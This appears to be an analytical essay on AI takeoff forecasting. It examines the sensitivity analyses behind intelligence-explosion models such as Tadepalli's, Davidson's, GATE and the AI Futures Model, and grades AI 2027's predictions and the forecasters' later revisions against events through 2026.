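There is now some evidence on a simple form of research taste. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions when an employee had chosen an unproductive direction, and asked AI models what they would have done next. An AI judge that could see how each session turned out compared the models' suggestions with the employees' choices. It rated the suggestions from the best model of November 2025 better 51% of the time, and those from Mythos Preview in April 2026 better 64% of the time. For 127 other moments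 when the employee had made a strong choice, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time.

Mythos Preview can therefore often improve on a researcher's mistakes, but AI models rarely improve on good decisions. The test also covers only the next step within a project that a person chose. To estimate the taste parameter, researchers would need to have AI models of different sizes and people choose whole experiments with equal compute budgets, then compare how much each group improved the software.

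## What an uncertainty analysis should report

A takeoff forecast depends on many uncertain parameters, whose errors can offset or reinforce each other. A Monte Carlo simulation shows the resulting spread of forecasts, and a sensitivity analysis shows which parameters produce it. Both can mislead if the forecaster leaves out a parameter, gives one too narrow a range or ignores a link between two. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI documents these choices in enough detail for readers to check their effects.

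### Why changing one parameter at a time is not enough

In the simplest sensitivity analysis, the forecaster varies one parameter at a time across its range, holds the others at their best guesses, and records how much the forecast changes. This method misses interactions, which are effects that appear only when two or more parameters change together.

Suppose an explosion requires two conditions, each governed by its own parameter, and neither is met at the forecaster's best guess. An analysis that varies one parameter at a time would never produce an explosion, so it would rate both parameters as unimportant, even though together they determine whether an explosion occurs.

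A variance-based analysis varies all the parameters at once. Tadepalli follows the work of Ilya Sobol' and of Andrea Saltelli and colleagues, in which each parameter x gets an index:

S = 1 − E[Var(Y | x)] / Var(Y)

Y is the model's result, and Var(Y) is its variance when every parameter varies. Var(Y | x) is the variance that remains once we know x exactly, and E averages this over the possible values of x. S is therefore the share of the variance we could expect to remove by learning x. It is 1 if x alone determines the result and 0 if learning x alone removes none of the variance.

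We can calculate the index by hand for the two-condition example. Suppose each condition holds with probability 1/2, independently of the other, and let Y be 1 if there is an explosion and 0 if not. The probability p of an explosion is then 1/4, and the variance of Y is p(1 − p), or 3/16. If we learn that the first condition holds, the result still depends on the second, and the variance is 1/4. If we learn that the first condition fails, there can be no explosion, and the variance is 0. The average of these two variances is 1/8, which is two-thirds of 3/16, so S is 1/3. The second condition has the same index. The remaining third of the variance comes from the interaction between the conditions, which we can remove only by learning both.

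For a larger model, a computer can estimate S by running the model in pairs, with the same value of x in both runs and fresh draws of everything else. S is 1 if the two results always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as chance predicts. Tadepalli used a method of this kind, called a pick-freeze design.

### Two conditions for an explosion

Tadepalli's model divides AI research into tasks AI can do and tasks that still need people. The tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution σ below 1. The model holds the number of human researchers and the amount of compute for running AI fixed, so research can speed up only through better software. Software can improve in efficiency (how much research a unit of compute does on the tasks AI can handle) or in capability (the share of tasks AI can handle).

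Efficiency alone cannot sustain an acceleration because, as in Jones and Tonetti's model, the tasks still done by people would eventually limit research. If AI did 90% of tasks and σ were 0.61, research effort could not exceed about 370 times what the human staff could do by themselves.

Capability alone cannot sustain an acceleration either. If AI learns new tasks without becoming more efficient, the AI workforce that a fixed stock of compute can run does not grow, and each task gets less compute.

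The slower of the two kinds of progress therefore determines whether research keeps accelerating. Tadepalli calculates a return for each, and an explosion requires both to exceed 1:

efficiency returns = g_ν / g_R

capability returns = k · s · g_h / ((1 − σ) · g_R)

The efficiency returns are the familiar r, where g_ν is the growth of efficiency and g_R is the growth of research labour.

Estimating the capability returns takes a longer calculation, because nobody has published a list of all AI research tasks that shows which ones AI can do. Tadepalli infers the growth in capability from time horizons, assuming that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and no longer ones. The growth of the horizon is g_h, and s is the share of it that comes from better software rather than larger training runs. The index k describes how quickly the amount of work falls as tasks get longer. Each doubling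 of the horizon lets AI take over a fraction 1 − 2^(−k) of the remaining human work, which is 60% at the baseline k.

The table shows the six inputs, with growth rates in log points a year. A log-normal distribution is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and a log-uniform one is flat on that scale. The last column gives each input's index S.

| Input | Baseline | Range | Distribution | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
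| Efficiency growth (g_ν) | 0.92 | 0.42–2.02 | Log-normal | 45% |
| Growth of research labour (g_R) | 0.86 | 0.64–1.15 | Log-uniform | 11% |
| Task-length index (k) | 1.31 | 0.52–1.87 | Log-uniform | 2% |
| Elasticity between tasks (σ) | 0.61 | 0–0.83 | Uniform | 2% |
| Software's share of horizon growth (s) | 0.46 | 0.31–0.71 | Uniform | 1% |
| Growth of the time horizon (g_h) | 1.93 | 1.57–2.36 | Log-normal | 0% |

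### Results from 200,000 draws

Tadepalli drew the six inputs 200,000 times and calculated both returns for each draw.

| | Baseline | Median draw | 95% interval | Draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.44–2.21 | 49% |

Both conditions hold in 49% of the draws, only the capability condition in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%.

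The baseline for capability returns is well above the median draw because some parameters' baselines are not in the middle of their ranges. For example, the baseline for σ is 0.61, but its draws are spread evenly between 0 and 0.83 and average about 0.42. A reader who saw only "3.45 (0.60 to 8.22)" would wrongly take 3.45 for the centre of the simulated results.

Of the six inputs, efficiency growth matters most. Learning its exact value would remove 45% of the variance, while learning the exact values of the other five together would remove 24%. The remaining 31% comes from interactions between efficiency growth and the other inputs.

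Perfect knowledge of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the variance on average, which would still leave plenty of doubt. A yes-or-no result with a 49% chance has a variance of about 0.25. Cutting that by 45% leaves about as much variance as a result with an 84% chance, or odds of about five to one.

The fifths of draws with the slowest and fastest efficiency growth are more informative. In the slowest fifth, 0% of draws have an explosion, because efficiency almost never grows faster than research labour. In the fastest fifth, 85% do, because efficiency always grows faster than research labour and the capability condition fails in only 15% of draws.

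Varying one parameter at a time would have missed that 15%. If any one of k, s, σ or g_h moves from its baseline to the least favourable end of its range, the capability returns stay above 1. Setting k to 0.52 lowers them to about 1.4, as does setting σ to 0. Making both changes lowers them to 0.54, and the condition fails.

Efficiency returns are the lower of the two in 80% of draws. Tadepalli considers this finding more robust than the 49% figure because it doesn't depend on whether either return is above or below 1. It also doesn't depend on the growth rate of research labour, since both returns are divided by that same rate.

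### Why 49% is not a probability

With 200,000 draws, the sampling error on the 49% is about 0.2 percentage points. This error reflects how well the simulation has explored the chosen distributions, not whether the distributions or the equations are right.

Tadepalli describes the 49% as the share of draws from distributions chosen to cover the published evidence. He writes that the data are too noisy to support a precise probability, even for someone who accepts the model, and that they come from past AI development. The growth rates for efficiency and labour also cover different periods.

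Small changes to the distributions have large effects. Tadepalli sets the width of the distribution for efficiency growth by averaging the uncertainties he assigns to the four underlying estimates, which leaves out the disagreement between them. The resulting range, 0.42 to 2.02, excludes the lowest of the four, 0.09 (1.09× a year). Dropping that estimate raises the average to 2.9× a year, and about 68% of draws then meet the efficiency condition and nearly 60% meet both conditions.

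If we keep all four estimates and draw from one at a time, in proportion to their weights, the range extends below 0.1, but about 57% of draws still meet the efficiency condition. So the interval around efficiency growth can become much wider with almost no change in the headline share.

Changing the model's equations can matter more than changing its inputs. The model leaves out compute for experiments, which Tadepalli calls one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. If the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour is 1, Whitfill and Wu's condition raises the threshold for efficiency returns to 2 or 3, depending on compute's share of spending. Only about 8% of the same draws exceed 2, and about 1% exceed 3. The comparison is rough because the draws measure research effort by labour alone. Still, no input in the table could change the result that much within its range without also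 implying very slow efficiency progress.

The model also omits factors that could make an explosion more likely. It treats AI that chooses research directions better than any person only as more efficient at that task, so it leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman research taste. The share of tasks that AI can do approaches 100% in the model but never reaches it, so the model is unsuitable for studying full automation.

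Results calculated from the baseline alone need the same caution. Tadepalli suggests that policymakers who want to slow AI progress could target efficiency, and estimates from the baseline that lowering efficiency returns by about 6% would rule out an explosion in the model. At the top of the 95% interval, the reduction would have to be 60%.

### How other forecasters have handled uncertainty

#### Davidson's simulations

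*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson 2023) reports a takeoff of about 5 years from the author's best guesses, but about 3 years in the median simulation. Part of the difference arises because the gap in effective compute between AI that can automate 20% of tasks and AGI cannot be larger than the distance from today's AI to AGI, so simulations in which AGI needs little compute cannot have a large gap. This constraint lowered the median gap from 4 orders of magnitude to about 3.3, and the median takeoff to about 4 years. The possibility that AI research is easier to automate than the rest of the economy removed roughly another year.

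Drawing the two inputs independently would have produced impossible combinations and a longer takeoff. A model's result using the best guess for each input also cannot replace the middle of its simulated results, as Tadepalli's capability returns show.

Davidson published his own beliefs and the simulated results in separate tables. For tasks in software and hardware research, the median simulated takeoff took 4.3 years and the slowest tenth took more than 14.6. His own figures were 5 and 25 years. He called the adjustments "eye-ball" ones and gave no calculation for them, but the separate tables show how much of the final range comes from his judgement. The simulated figures leave out runs in which AI had not automated all cognitive tasks by 2100, so they give the chance of a takeoff of a given length only if that automation happens by then.

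Epoch AI, which ran the simulations, published a second set that assumed automating all tasks would take less compute. No one can measure how much compute that would take, so it is useful for readers who disagree with Davidson's distribution to see results for another one.

#### *GATE*'s ranges

*GATE* gives a default and a range for each technical parameter, usually with an explanation, but the explanations differ greatly in strength. Epoch AI based the starting efficiency of hardware on the price and speed of a widely used chip, and allowed about a factor of ten for error. For the maximum possible efficiency of software, it compared three rough arguments, based on the theory of image recognition, the computation a human brain performs in 30 years, and the past pace of progress. The resulting estimates of further improvement ranged from a factor of about 10,000 to a factor of about 1 trillion.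 The permitted range for the parameter is a factor of 50 to 100 million.

A range without a distribution shows which results are possible but not how likely they are. *GATE* also offers preset bundles that set parameters to their 5th, 50th or 95th percentiles. Setting every input to its 5th percentile does not give a 5th-percentile forecast. If a result were the sum of six independent, normally distributed inputs with equal variances, only about one draw in 36,000 would fall below the result of setting all six to their 5th percentiles. The 5th- and 95th-percentile bundles are useful as extreme scenarios, but readers could easily mistake them for the ends of a 90% interval.

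*GATE* has an optional uncertainty module that makes the planner in the simulated economy unsure whether AI can ever automate everything, so the planner may invest more cautiously. The true path in the simulation still ends in full automation, so the module does not represent the forecaster's own uncertainty about whether full automation will happen.

Epoch AI acknowledges that testing plausible parameter values cannot fully address the model's structural limits, which include omitting training data and using a single measure for all algorithmic progress.

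#### The AI Futures Model's draws and adjustments

The AI Futures Model uses correlated distributions for some parameters. In its simulations, AI that improves quickly at coding also tends to improve quickly in research taste, so early automation tends to come with a fast takeoff. With Lifland's parameters, doubling times shrink as sharply as in AI 2027's takeoff model in 17% of all simulations, but in 35% of those in which a superhuman coder arrives in 2027. Reporting separate distributions for the two forecasts would hide this connection.

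Lifland and Kokotajlo then adjusted the results by judgement. Lifland moved his median timeline from late 2030 to mid-2032 and his 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data. He had made a similar adjustment to the AI 2027 model and thought events had supported it. Kokotajlo moved his dates back by a year and widened his range in both directions.

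Lifland added 23 years to the upper end of his forecast without deriving them from a simulation, and they make up a sizeable part of the final range. Such an adjustment is a reasonable way to account for errors that a modeller suspects but cannot identify. However, it means that narrowing the distribution for any one parameter would reduce only part of the uncertainty in his forecast.

#### METR's simpler model

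Kwa built his February 2026 model for METR to be easier to understand than the AI Futures Model. In it, software efficiency follows the usual law of motion. Research effort combines compute with human labour, and people work only on tasks AI cannot do. The share of tasks AI can do follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows.

Kwa assumed that AI could do 25% to 50% of the tasks in January 2026, which corresponds to a speed-up of 1.33 to 2 times. He also assumed that effective compute must grow by a factor of 4.5 to 67 for that share to rise from 50% to 73%. For β, he used a range of 0.3 to 1. He drew the parameters independently from triangular distributions, which give zero probability to values outside their limits.

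Kwa's sensitivity analysis changes one parameter at a time but draws the others at random, which is better than holding them at their best guesses. It plots the median date for 99% automation of AI research against each parameter. Slower automation and a higher β delay the date most, and the other parameters have modest effects. A plot for one parameter still cannot show the combined effect of two unfavourable values, but Kwa concludes in the text that dates after 2036 would need both slow automation and a high β.

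Independent triangular distributions make such combinations rare. If each distribution peaks in the middle of its range, 8% of draws fall in the highest fifth of any one range, and fewer than 1% fall in the highest fifth of two given ranges at once. This probably helps explain why the model assigns so little probability to late dates.

One of the AI Futures Model's developers objected that the simpler model seemed "implausibly confident" that AI would automate 99% of AI research before 2040. Kwa agreed that his own views were more uncertain than the model's output and said he had no well-considered probabilities.

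The objection seems right, and the list of inputs suggests another reason for the narrow range. Kwa names the measurement of algorithmic progress as one of the two main uncertainties in timelines, but he gives its starting rate as a single figure, 5× a year. He also specifies only one path each for the growth of human labour and compute. The simulation therefore omits much of the uncertainty about the input that matters most in Tadepalli's analysis.

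Kwa also argues that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it. A complete forecast would have to include the chance of each, but his simulation has no parameter for either.

### What a forecast should state

No published forecast discussed here follows all of these practices, but each would help readers judge a result or correct it later.

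- **Origin of each parameter.** A forecast should separate measurements on AI from values that come from other fields or from judgement, and give the number of observations behind each measurement. Tadepalli's k describes the spread of all AI research work, but his baseline rests on just 15 METR tasks longer than four hours. Including tasks longer than one hour lowers k from 1.31 to 0.52.

- **Distribution and the reason for it.** Readers need to know whether a range covers only measurement error or also disagreements about method. Tadepalli's range for horizon growth comes from METR's interval for models released since 2023. It excludes the growth rates implied by the 196-day and 89-day doubling times. The index of 0% for this input therefore assumes that the choice of period is correct.

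- **Dependence between parameters.** Tadepalli drew his inputs independently because they came from unrelated data, but quantities can be related even when different people measured them. Faster efficiency progress should also raise software's share of horizon growth, for instance. A correlation of 0.5 between the growth of efficiency and of research labour would narrow the 95% interval for efficiency returns from 0.45–2.52 to about 0.5–2.1. Forecasters who cannot estimate a correlation can show the results for several.

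- **Results from rival equations.** Forecasters should report these separately before combining them. An average of one model with a compute bottleneck and one without it might suggest a moderate chance of an explosion when neither model does. Any weights for the average are judgements too, and readers may want to choose their own.

- **A global sensitivity analysis for each main result.** A parameter can be unimportant for one question and decisive for another. For a given r, for example, the size of λ affects how long an explosion takes but not whether one occurs. The analysis should include groups of parameters as well as single ones. Tadepalli's five less important inputs have indices that add up to 16%, but learning all five would remove 24% of the variance.

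- **The model's output and the author's own view.** If a forecast turns out wrong, readers should be able to tell whether the model or the later adjustment was at fault. The author should give a reason and a size for each adjustment, as Lifland did for several of his.

- **Code and inputs with version numbers.** Published descriptions often disagree with themselves. In the *GATE* paper, the default for the maximum efficiency of software is 10,000 in a table and 100,000 in the text. The table also gives 0.0625 as the default for λ in software research, where the text gives 0.14. Davidson's summary puts the 90th percentile for takeoff at 12.5 years in one place and about 11 in another. A saved version of the code, with the exact inputs for each published result, would show which numbers the forecaster used.

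## Testing the models against events

Modellers can test a model against the data they built it from, data they held back while fitting it, or events that happened after they published it. Most of the evidence for takeoff models comes from the first test, which is the weakest. AI 2027 made dated, numerical predictions, so modellers can check some of its inputs against events since April 2025.

### Why a good fit to the past is weak evidence

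The same record of software efficiency fits different values of r, depending on how fast research effort grew. Gains of 2.7× a year could come from an r of 1.6 with effort growing 1.9× a year, or from an r of 0.86 with effort growing 3.2× a year. Both pairs lie within the published ranges.

If AI takes over all the research, with compute no longer growing and β equal to 1, the first doubling of efficiency takes 8.4 months in both cases. The fifth takes less than 2 months with the higher r and about a year with the lower one. The model with the higher r therefore predicts an explosion and the other a slowdown, although both fit the record before automation perfectly.

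Holding data back can help researchers choose between equations, as Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues did for algorithmic progress. But the held-back data come from the same period of human research, so this test can't show what happens after automation.

Predicting the future is harder, and one forecast has already turned out to rely on a bad input. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report estimated the compute needed for transformative AI by comparison with the human brain, and gave a median date of 2050. A reader's comment under *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* quotes a retrospective by Scott Alexander, which finds that Cotra was close on spending and the price of compute but assumed algorithmic progress of 30% a year when the true figure was about 200%. Over six years, the assumed rate gives a gain of about 5×, while the true rate gives about 730×. Her estimate of algorithmic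 progress came mainly from one study of an image-recognition task that was already easy, and she had said it was the input she was least sure of.

Davidson's 2023 model had a milder version of the same problem. Compute and algorithms both improved faster than he expected, and AI Futures Project reports that with newer data his model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. These errors are in the inputs, so modellers can correct them without changing the takeoff equations, which no event has tested yet.

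### Grading AI 2027

AI 2027 was a scenario, so its dates were not exactly its authors' forecasts. Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that its timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the group started writing. By publication, that median had moved from 2027 to 2028.

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the AI 2027 scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened. For each quantity, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) estimates a pace of progress, where 100% means events kept up with the scenario and 50% means they moved half as fast.

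| Quantity | AI 2027 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 85% by mid-2025, from 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | A typical run of the timelines model | 104% of the predicted pace |
| 80% time horizon | The graph on the website, which contained an error | 66% of the predicted pace |
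| Compute | Continued fast growth | Mostly on pace, though the largest training run may not have grown |

The overall figure depended on how the graders averaged the 15 predictions, seven of which concerned compute. Weighting all 15 equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The graders preferred to average within each category first, which gave 58–66%, and they summarised this as roughly 65%. They argued that most of the uncertainty lies outside compute, since it is harder to predict how capable a given amount of compute will make an AI. This is reasonable, but the choice of average changed the result by up to 26 percentage points.

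The lowest score was for how much AI speeds up software research. In a reply to a critic on Second Thoughts, a grader attributed a figure of 17% for this category mostly to a change of mind about the starting level. AI 2027 appeared before METR's trial found that AI slowed experienced developers down. The AI Futures Project explains that it lowered its estimate for early 2025 after the trial, and that its estimate for late 2025 was then about the same as its original estimate for early 2025. Much of the apparent delay therefore reflects an error in the starting estimate.

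*Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside check from autumn 2025, was more favourable. It found that every prediction timed for August 2025 had essentially come true by the end of September, and described progress as only one month behind. But the scenario was about five months old in August, so five months of predicted progress had taken about six. That is roughly 83% of the predicted pace, not far from the graders' higher averages.

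In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised the estimate in August to 70–90%, depending on the metrics and how they were averaged. Some of the rise came from a change in what they scored. They dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the poor result on SWE-bench, and the late-2025 compute predictions, and they scored the speed-up from public and internal AI models separately. The two gradings therefore don't show by themselves that progress accelerated between February and August.

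To turn a pace into a date, the group stretches the scenario's calendar. The scenario starts at 2025.25 and reaches an automated coder around the start of 2027, 1.75 years later. At a pace p, the date is

2025.25 + 1.75/p

| Pace | Automated coder |
|---|---|
| 60% | early 2028 |
| 65% | end of 2027 |
| 75% | mid-2027 |
| 90% | early 2027 |

This calculation assumes a constant pace. In February the graders thought the pace would fall because they expected growth in compute and research staff to slow. At a constant 65%, the scenario's takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for the expected slowdown moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

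The grading of AI 2027 tests the growth of compute, the doubling time of the horizon and the current speed-up. Until 2027, the scenario doesn't depend heavily on the returns to research effort, the elasticity of substitution or the progress multipliers of 25 to 2,000, so the grading doesn't test them. AI 2027 could therefore be wrong about takeoff even if it had scored 100% so far.

Some predictions had little to do with any model parameter. The group's largest miss in August was public concern about AI, which had not risen in the survey the group used to measure it. In the discussion of the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, one author suggested that the group should perhaps have left this category out, since public awareness doesn't change how fast AI improves. China had also not consolidated its AI projects as the scenario described.

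### Why the authors' medians moved

Lifland and Kokotajlo have published their median dates for years, so readers can see what changed their minds. The dates below come mostly from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). They are for the arrival of AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, a higher standard than the automated coder.

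| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | The AI 2027 timelines models |
| July–August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 | Kokotajlo: a discussion with Ryan Greenblatt. Lifland: model corrections and METR's trial |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Kokotajlo: events slower than the scenario. Lifland: early results from the new model |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | The AI Futures Model |
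| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 | New horizon data and changed judgements |

The 2025 revisions came mostly from changes to the model. Corrections to equations and code moved the old model's output from August 2027 to November 2029. Greenblatt also influenced Kokotajlo, with observations that were closer to new data. In August 2025, Greenblatt noted that a 50% horizon of 8 hours had seemed possible by then if large training runs worked well, but that progress had been only somewhat faster than in the past. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours.

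The new model of December 2025 predicted a superhuman coder five years later than the old one, when both used Lifland's median inputs and superexponential growth. AI Futures Project divides the five years roughly as follows:

- 2 years because AI speeds up research less before it can automate coding, partly through diminishing returns that the old model had ignored
- 1 year because compute and research staff grow more slowly
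- 1 year because experiments need compute
- 1 year from new parameter estimates, including 0.6 years because 80% horizons had grown more slowly than expected.

New horizon data explain about an eighth of the change. The group acknowledged that its views had shifted more because of modelling improvements than because of new evidence.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for the arrival of an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. METR had released its new task suite and measured several new models, including Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. The previous December, Kokotajlo had thought it more likely than not that benchmark trends would slow within a year or two.

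Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from 3 years to 1, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That removes log₂ 3, or about 1.6, doublings, which would take about 6 months at 4 months each, or less if later doublings are faster. This change could therefore explain up to a third of his move. It may also count the same evidence twice, because he had already shortened his estimate of the doubling time in response to Opus 4.6, and it is unclear how much the model's usefulness added to the evidence from its measured horizon.

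The August 2026 update kept the horizon method but added two others, one based on revenue and one on how much AI speeds up coding. The simple version of the coding method extrapolates the gain over working without AI, which is the speed-up minus 1. Kokotajlo's median inputs were a current speed-up of 2×, a doubling time of 5 months for the gain and a speed-up of 20× for an automated coder. The gain has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date around May 2028.

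Each of these inputs is uncertain. A doubling time of 3.5 months, which the group derived from surveys of Anthropic's employees, gives a date of late 2027. A current speed-up of 1.04×, which Kokotajlo considered roughly a lower bound, gives spring 2030. We can at least remeasure these inputs every few months, unlike the horizon an automated coder needs.

All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason to be a little more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people chose the inputs for each method by judgement and the methods share one model of how compute and research staff will grow. AI Futures Project concedes that the people choosing the inputs may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

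The August update also clarified that the forecasts assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. Only some of the forecasters had assumed this before, so any difference between their earlier medians may be partly due to their different assumptions.

Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts stayed about four years apart through the first half of 2026, although they used the same model and saw the same evidence. One of them said in the August discussion that this was causing him "angst". The persistent gap suggests that a year of shared data may not bring forecasts together when forecasters judge the inputs differently.

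### The surprise of November 2026

The largest test so far came from METR's investigation of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, which Zvi Mowshowitz summarises in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3× to 3×) as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's contribution to research probably caused most of the acceleration.

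Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, quote METR's guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. They convert this into an AI-driven pace of 1.7×, which the AI 2027 scenario had placed five months later. On this measure, events had covered about 24 months of the scenario in 19 months, or about 125% of the scenario's pace. Three months earlier, the speed-up category had still been well behind the scenario.

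Their model had assigned this a low probability, less than 4% for a pace of 1.7× or more by November 2026, even with Kokotajlo's parameters, the most aggressive set. In the update, they all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of one before 2029. They put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35–65%.

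This move came mainly from new data, but how surprising the data were depends on METR's central estimate. At the bottom of METR's range, AI would raise the pace to only about 1.2×, which would hardly have been surprising. Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check the part most relevant to takeoff. Mowshowitz notes that public models alone could suggest a single jump with Mythos Preview and otherwise little change in the trend. The case for a sustained acceleration relies on scores from internal models.

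The update uses several methods to forecast the superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a pace of 1.7× in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Linear extrapolation of research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Rising research speed-up per point of capability | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's reported levels of research automation | late 2027 |
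| Exponential extrapolation of self-reported labour gains | mid-2028 |

Keeping only the runs that match an observation is a sound way to update a model, but here it discards at least 96% of them. The remaining runs come from the extreme end of distributions that the authors had chosen before the surprise. When so few runs survive, the equations may be wrong, and filtering cannot fix that. The authors looked for what had gone wrong but reached no strong conclusions. The predicted dates also depend on the filter, and they become later if the runs must also match a pace of 1.2× in May 2026.

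Mowshowitz thinks some people are overreacting. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and argues that forecasters should have made much of this update months earlier.

### Forecasts made without a takeoff model

Forecasters who relied on judgement or simple trends made many of the same errors as AI 2027. In a survey of forecasts for 2025, respondents expected a SWE-bench Verified score of 88% by the end of the year, but the best model reached 81%. They also underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two. AI 2027 slightly underestimated revenue and also overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, so its more elaborate model gave it no clear advantage on benchmarks.

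Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* finds that respondents who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to predict higher benchmark scores. But people can agree about benchmarks and still disagree about timelines. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Mechanize (a company that builds training environments for AI). They differ mainly on how much benchmark scores reveal about progress towards human-level AI, so a correct benchmark forecast would support both of them.

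In January 2026, Cotra forecast a 24-hour time horizon by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. By May, METR had estimated Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more, already above her 20th percentile. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15× to 1.3× in 2026, so METR's central estimate would have surprised him too. Forecasters with and without takeoff models seem to have made the same mistake in 2026.

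### Observations that would separate the models

The 80% horizon at the end of 2026 is a useful test because the predictions are far apart. The first two rows extrapolate from the horizon of just over one hour that METR measured for Opus 4.6 in February. The other two come from the February grading, which adjusted both models to follow AI 2027's calendar.

| Basis | 80% horizon at the end of 2026 |
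|---|---|
| Exponential, doubling every 131 days | about 6 hours |
| Exponential, doubling every 89 days | 12–13 hours |
| AI 2027 timelines model | about 3 work-weeks |
| AI Futures Model | about 1 year |

A measured horizon of a few hours would count against both superexponential curves at AI 2027's speed, but not against slower versions. METR's suite has too few long tasks to distinguish a three-week horizon from a one-year horizon. As another check, OpenAI's completion rates on real research tasks imply an 80% horizon of minutes. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasters should now rely on such data from inside AI companies, including Google, instead of benchmarks.

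To test the effect of compute bottlenecks, researchers could compare how much AI multiplies labour with how much faster AI progress goes. If software normally provides half of AI progress, as in the Amdahl example, an overall pace of 1.7× requires software to improve 2.4 times as fast. If the pace of software progress is proportional to research effort, the formula for combining compute and labour gives the increase in labour this would take:

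| Elasticity of substitution | Compute is half of spending | Compute is two-thirds of spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | impossible | impossible |
| 1 | 5.8× | 14× |
| 2 | 4.4× | 7× |

Anthropic's employees estimated in March that AI had multiplied their output by about four. If that figure and METR's central estimate of the acceleration are both roughly right, either compute and labour can replace each other fairly easily or better AI makes each experiment more valuable. A strict compute bottleneck would be very hard to reconcile with those two estimates. However, a labour gain of 2.7× would be enough to produce the acceleration at the bottom of METR's range, even with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, if compute is half of spending. Researchers could therefore learn a good deal about takeoff before it happens by narrowing the estimate of the acceleration.

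Repeated measurements could also distinguish a one-time jump from a feedback loop. If new training methods or one unusually good model caused the acceleration, the pace should level off near 2× or fall. If AI's contribution is compounding, the pace should keep rising through 2027 without a matching rise in compute growth. Kokotajlo's inputs from August imply a coding speed-up of about 6× by August 2027. If the gain doubled every 10 months instead of every 5, the speed-up would be 3.3×.

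The forecasts also differ now on research taste. In the typical run that matches METR's estimate, AI already had the taste of a median researcher in September 2026. The August update mentions unpublished, preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on research-taste tasks with checkable answers. If AI is much worse than a median researcher at choosing whole experiments, the February 2027 forecast loses much of its support.

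Redwood Research, Greenblatt's employer, published a more modest forecast for the same period in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027*. It predicts that AI in early 2027 will speed up research engineering by perhaps 2× and will complete a full day's engineering task more often than not. It also predicts that, by the middle of that year, events will have clearly falsified Anthropic's forecast of far more powerful AI.

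## Whether weakly supported parameters discredit takeoff timelines

Several of the parameters behind takeoff forecasts are guesses, and critics argue that equations cannot turn guesses into evidence. Their argument has four steps:

1. The forecast date depends strongly on some parameter.
2. No data constrain that parameter.
3. The date therefore repeats the modeller's opinion.
4. Presenting the opinion with equations gives it an authority it lacks.

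titotal makes a case of this kind against AI 2027's timelines model. As a physicist, titotal expects a model to have a strong conceptual justification or a good record against data before anyone bases decisions on it, and finds neither here. titotal doesn't mind "shoddy toy models" as an intellectual exercise, but objects to people treating them as rigorous research and planning their lives around them. titotal declines to offer a rival forecast, expecting that more precise dates would only add to the overconfidence, and thinks that even AI 2027's wide distributions severely understate the uncertainty.

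### The argument applied to one parameter

The doubling difficulty growth factor, d, is how much harder or easier each doubling of the time horizon is than the one before. It is a good test case because critics have attacked the assumption behind it more than any other.

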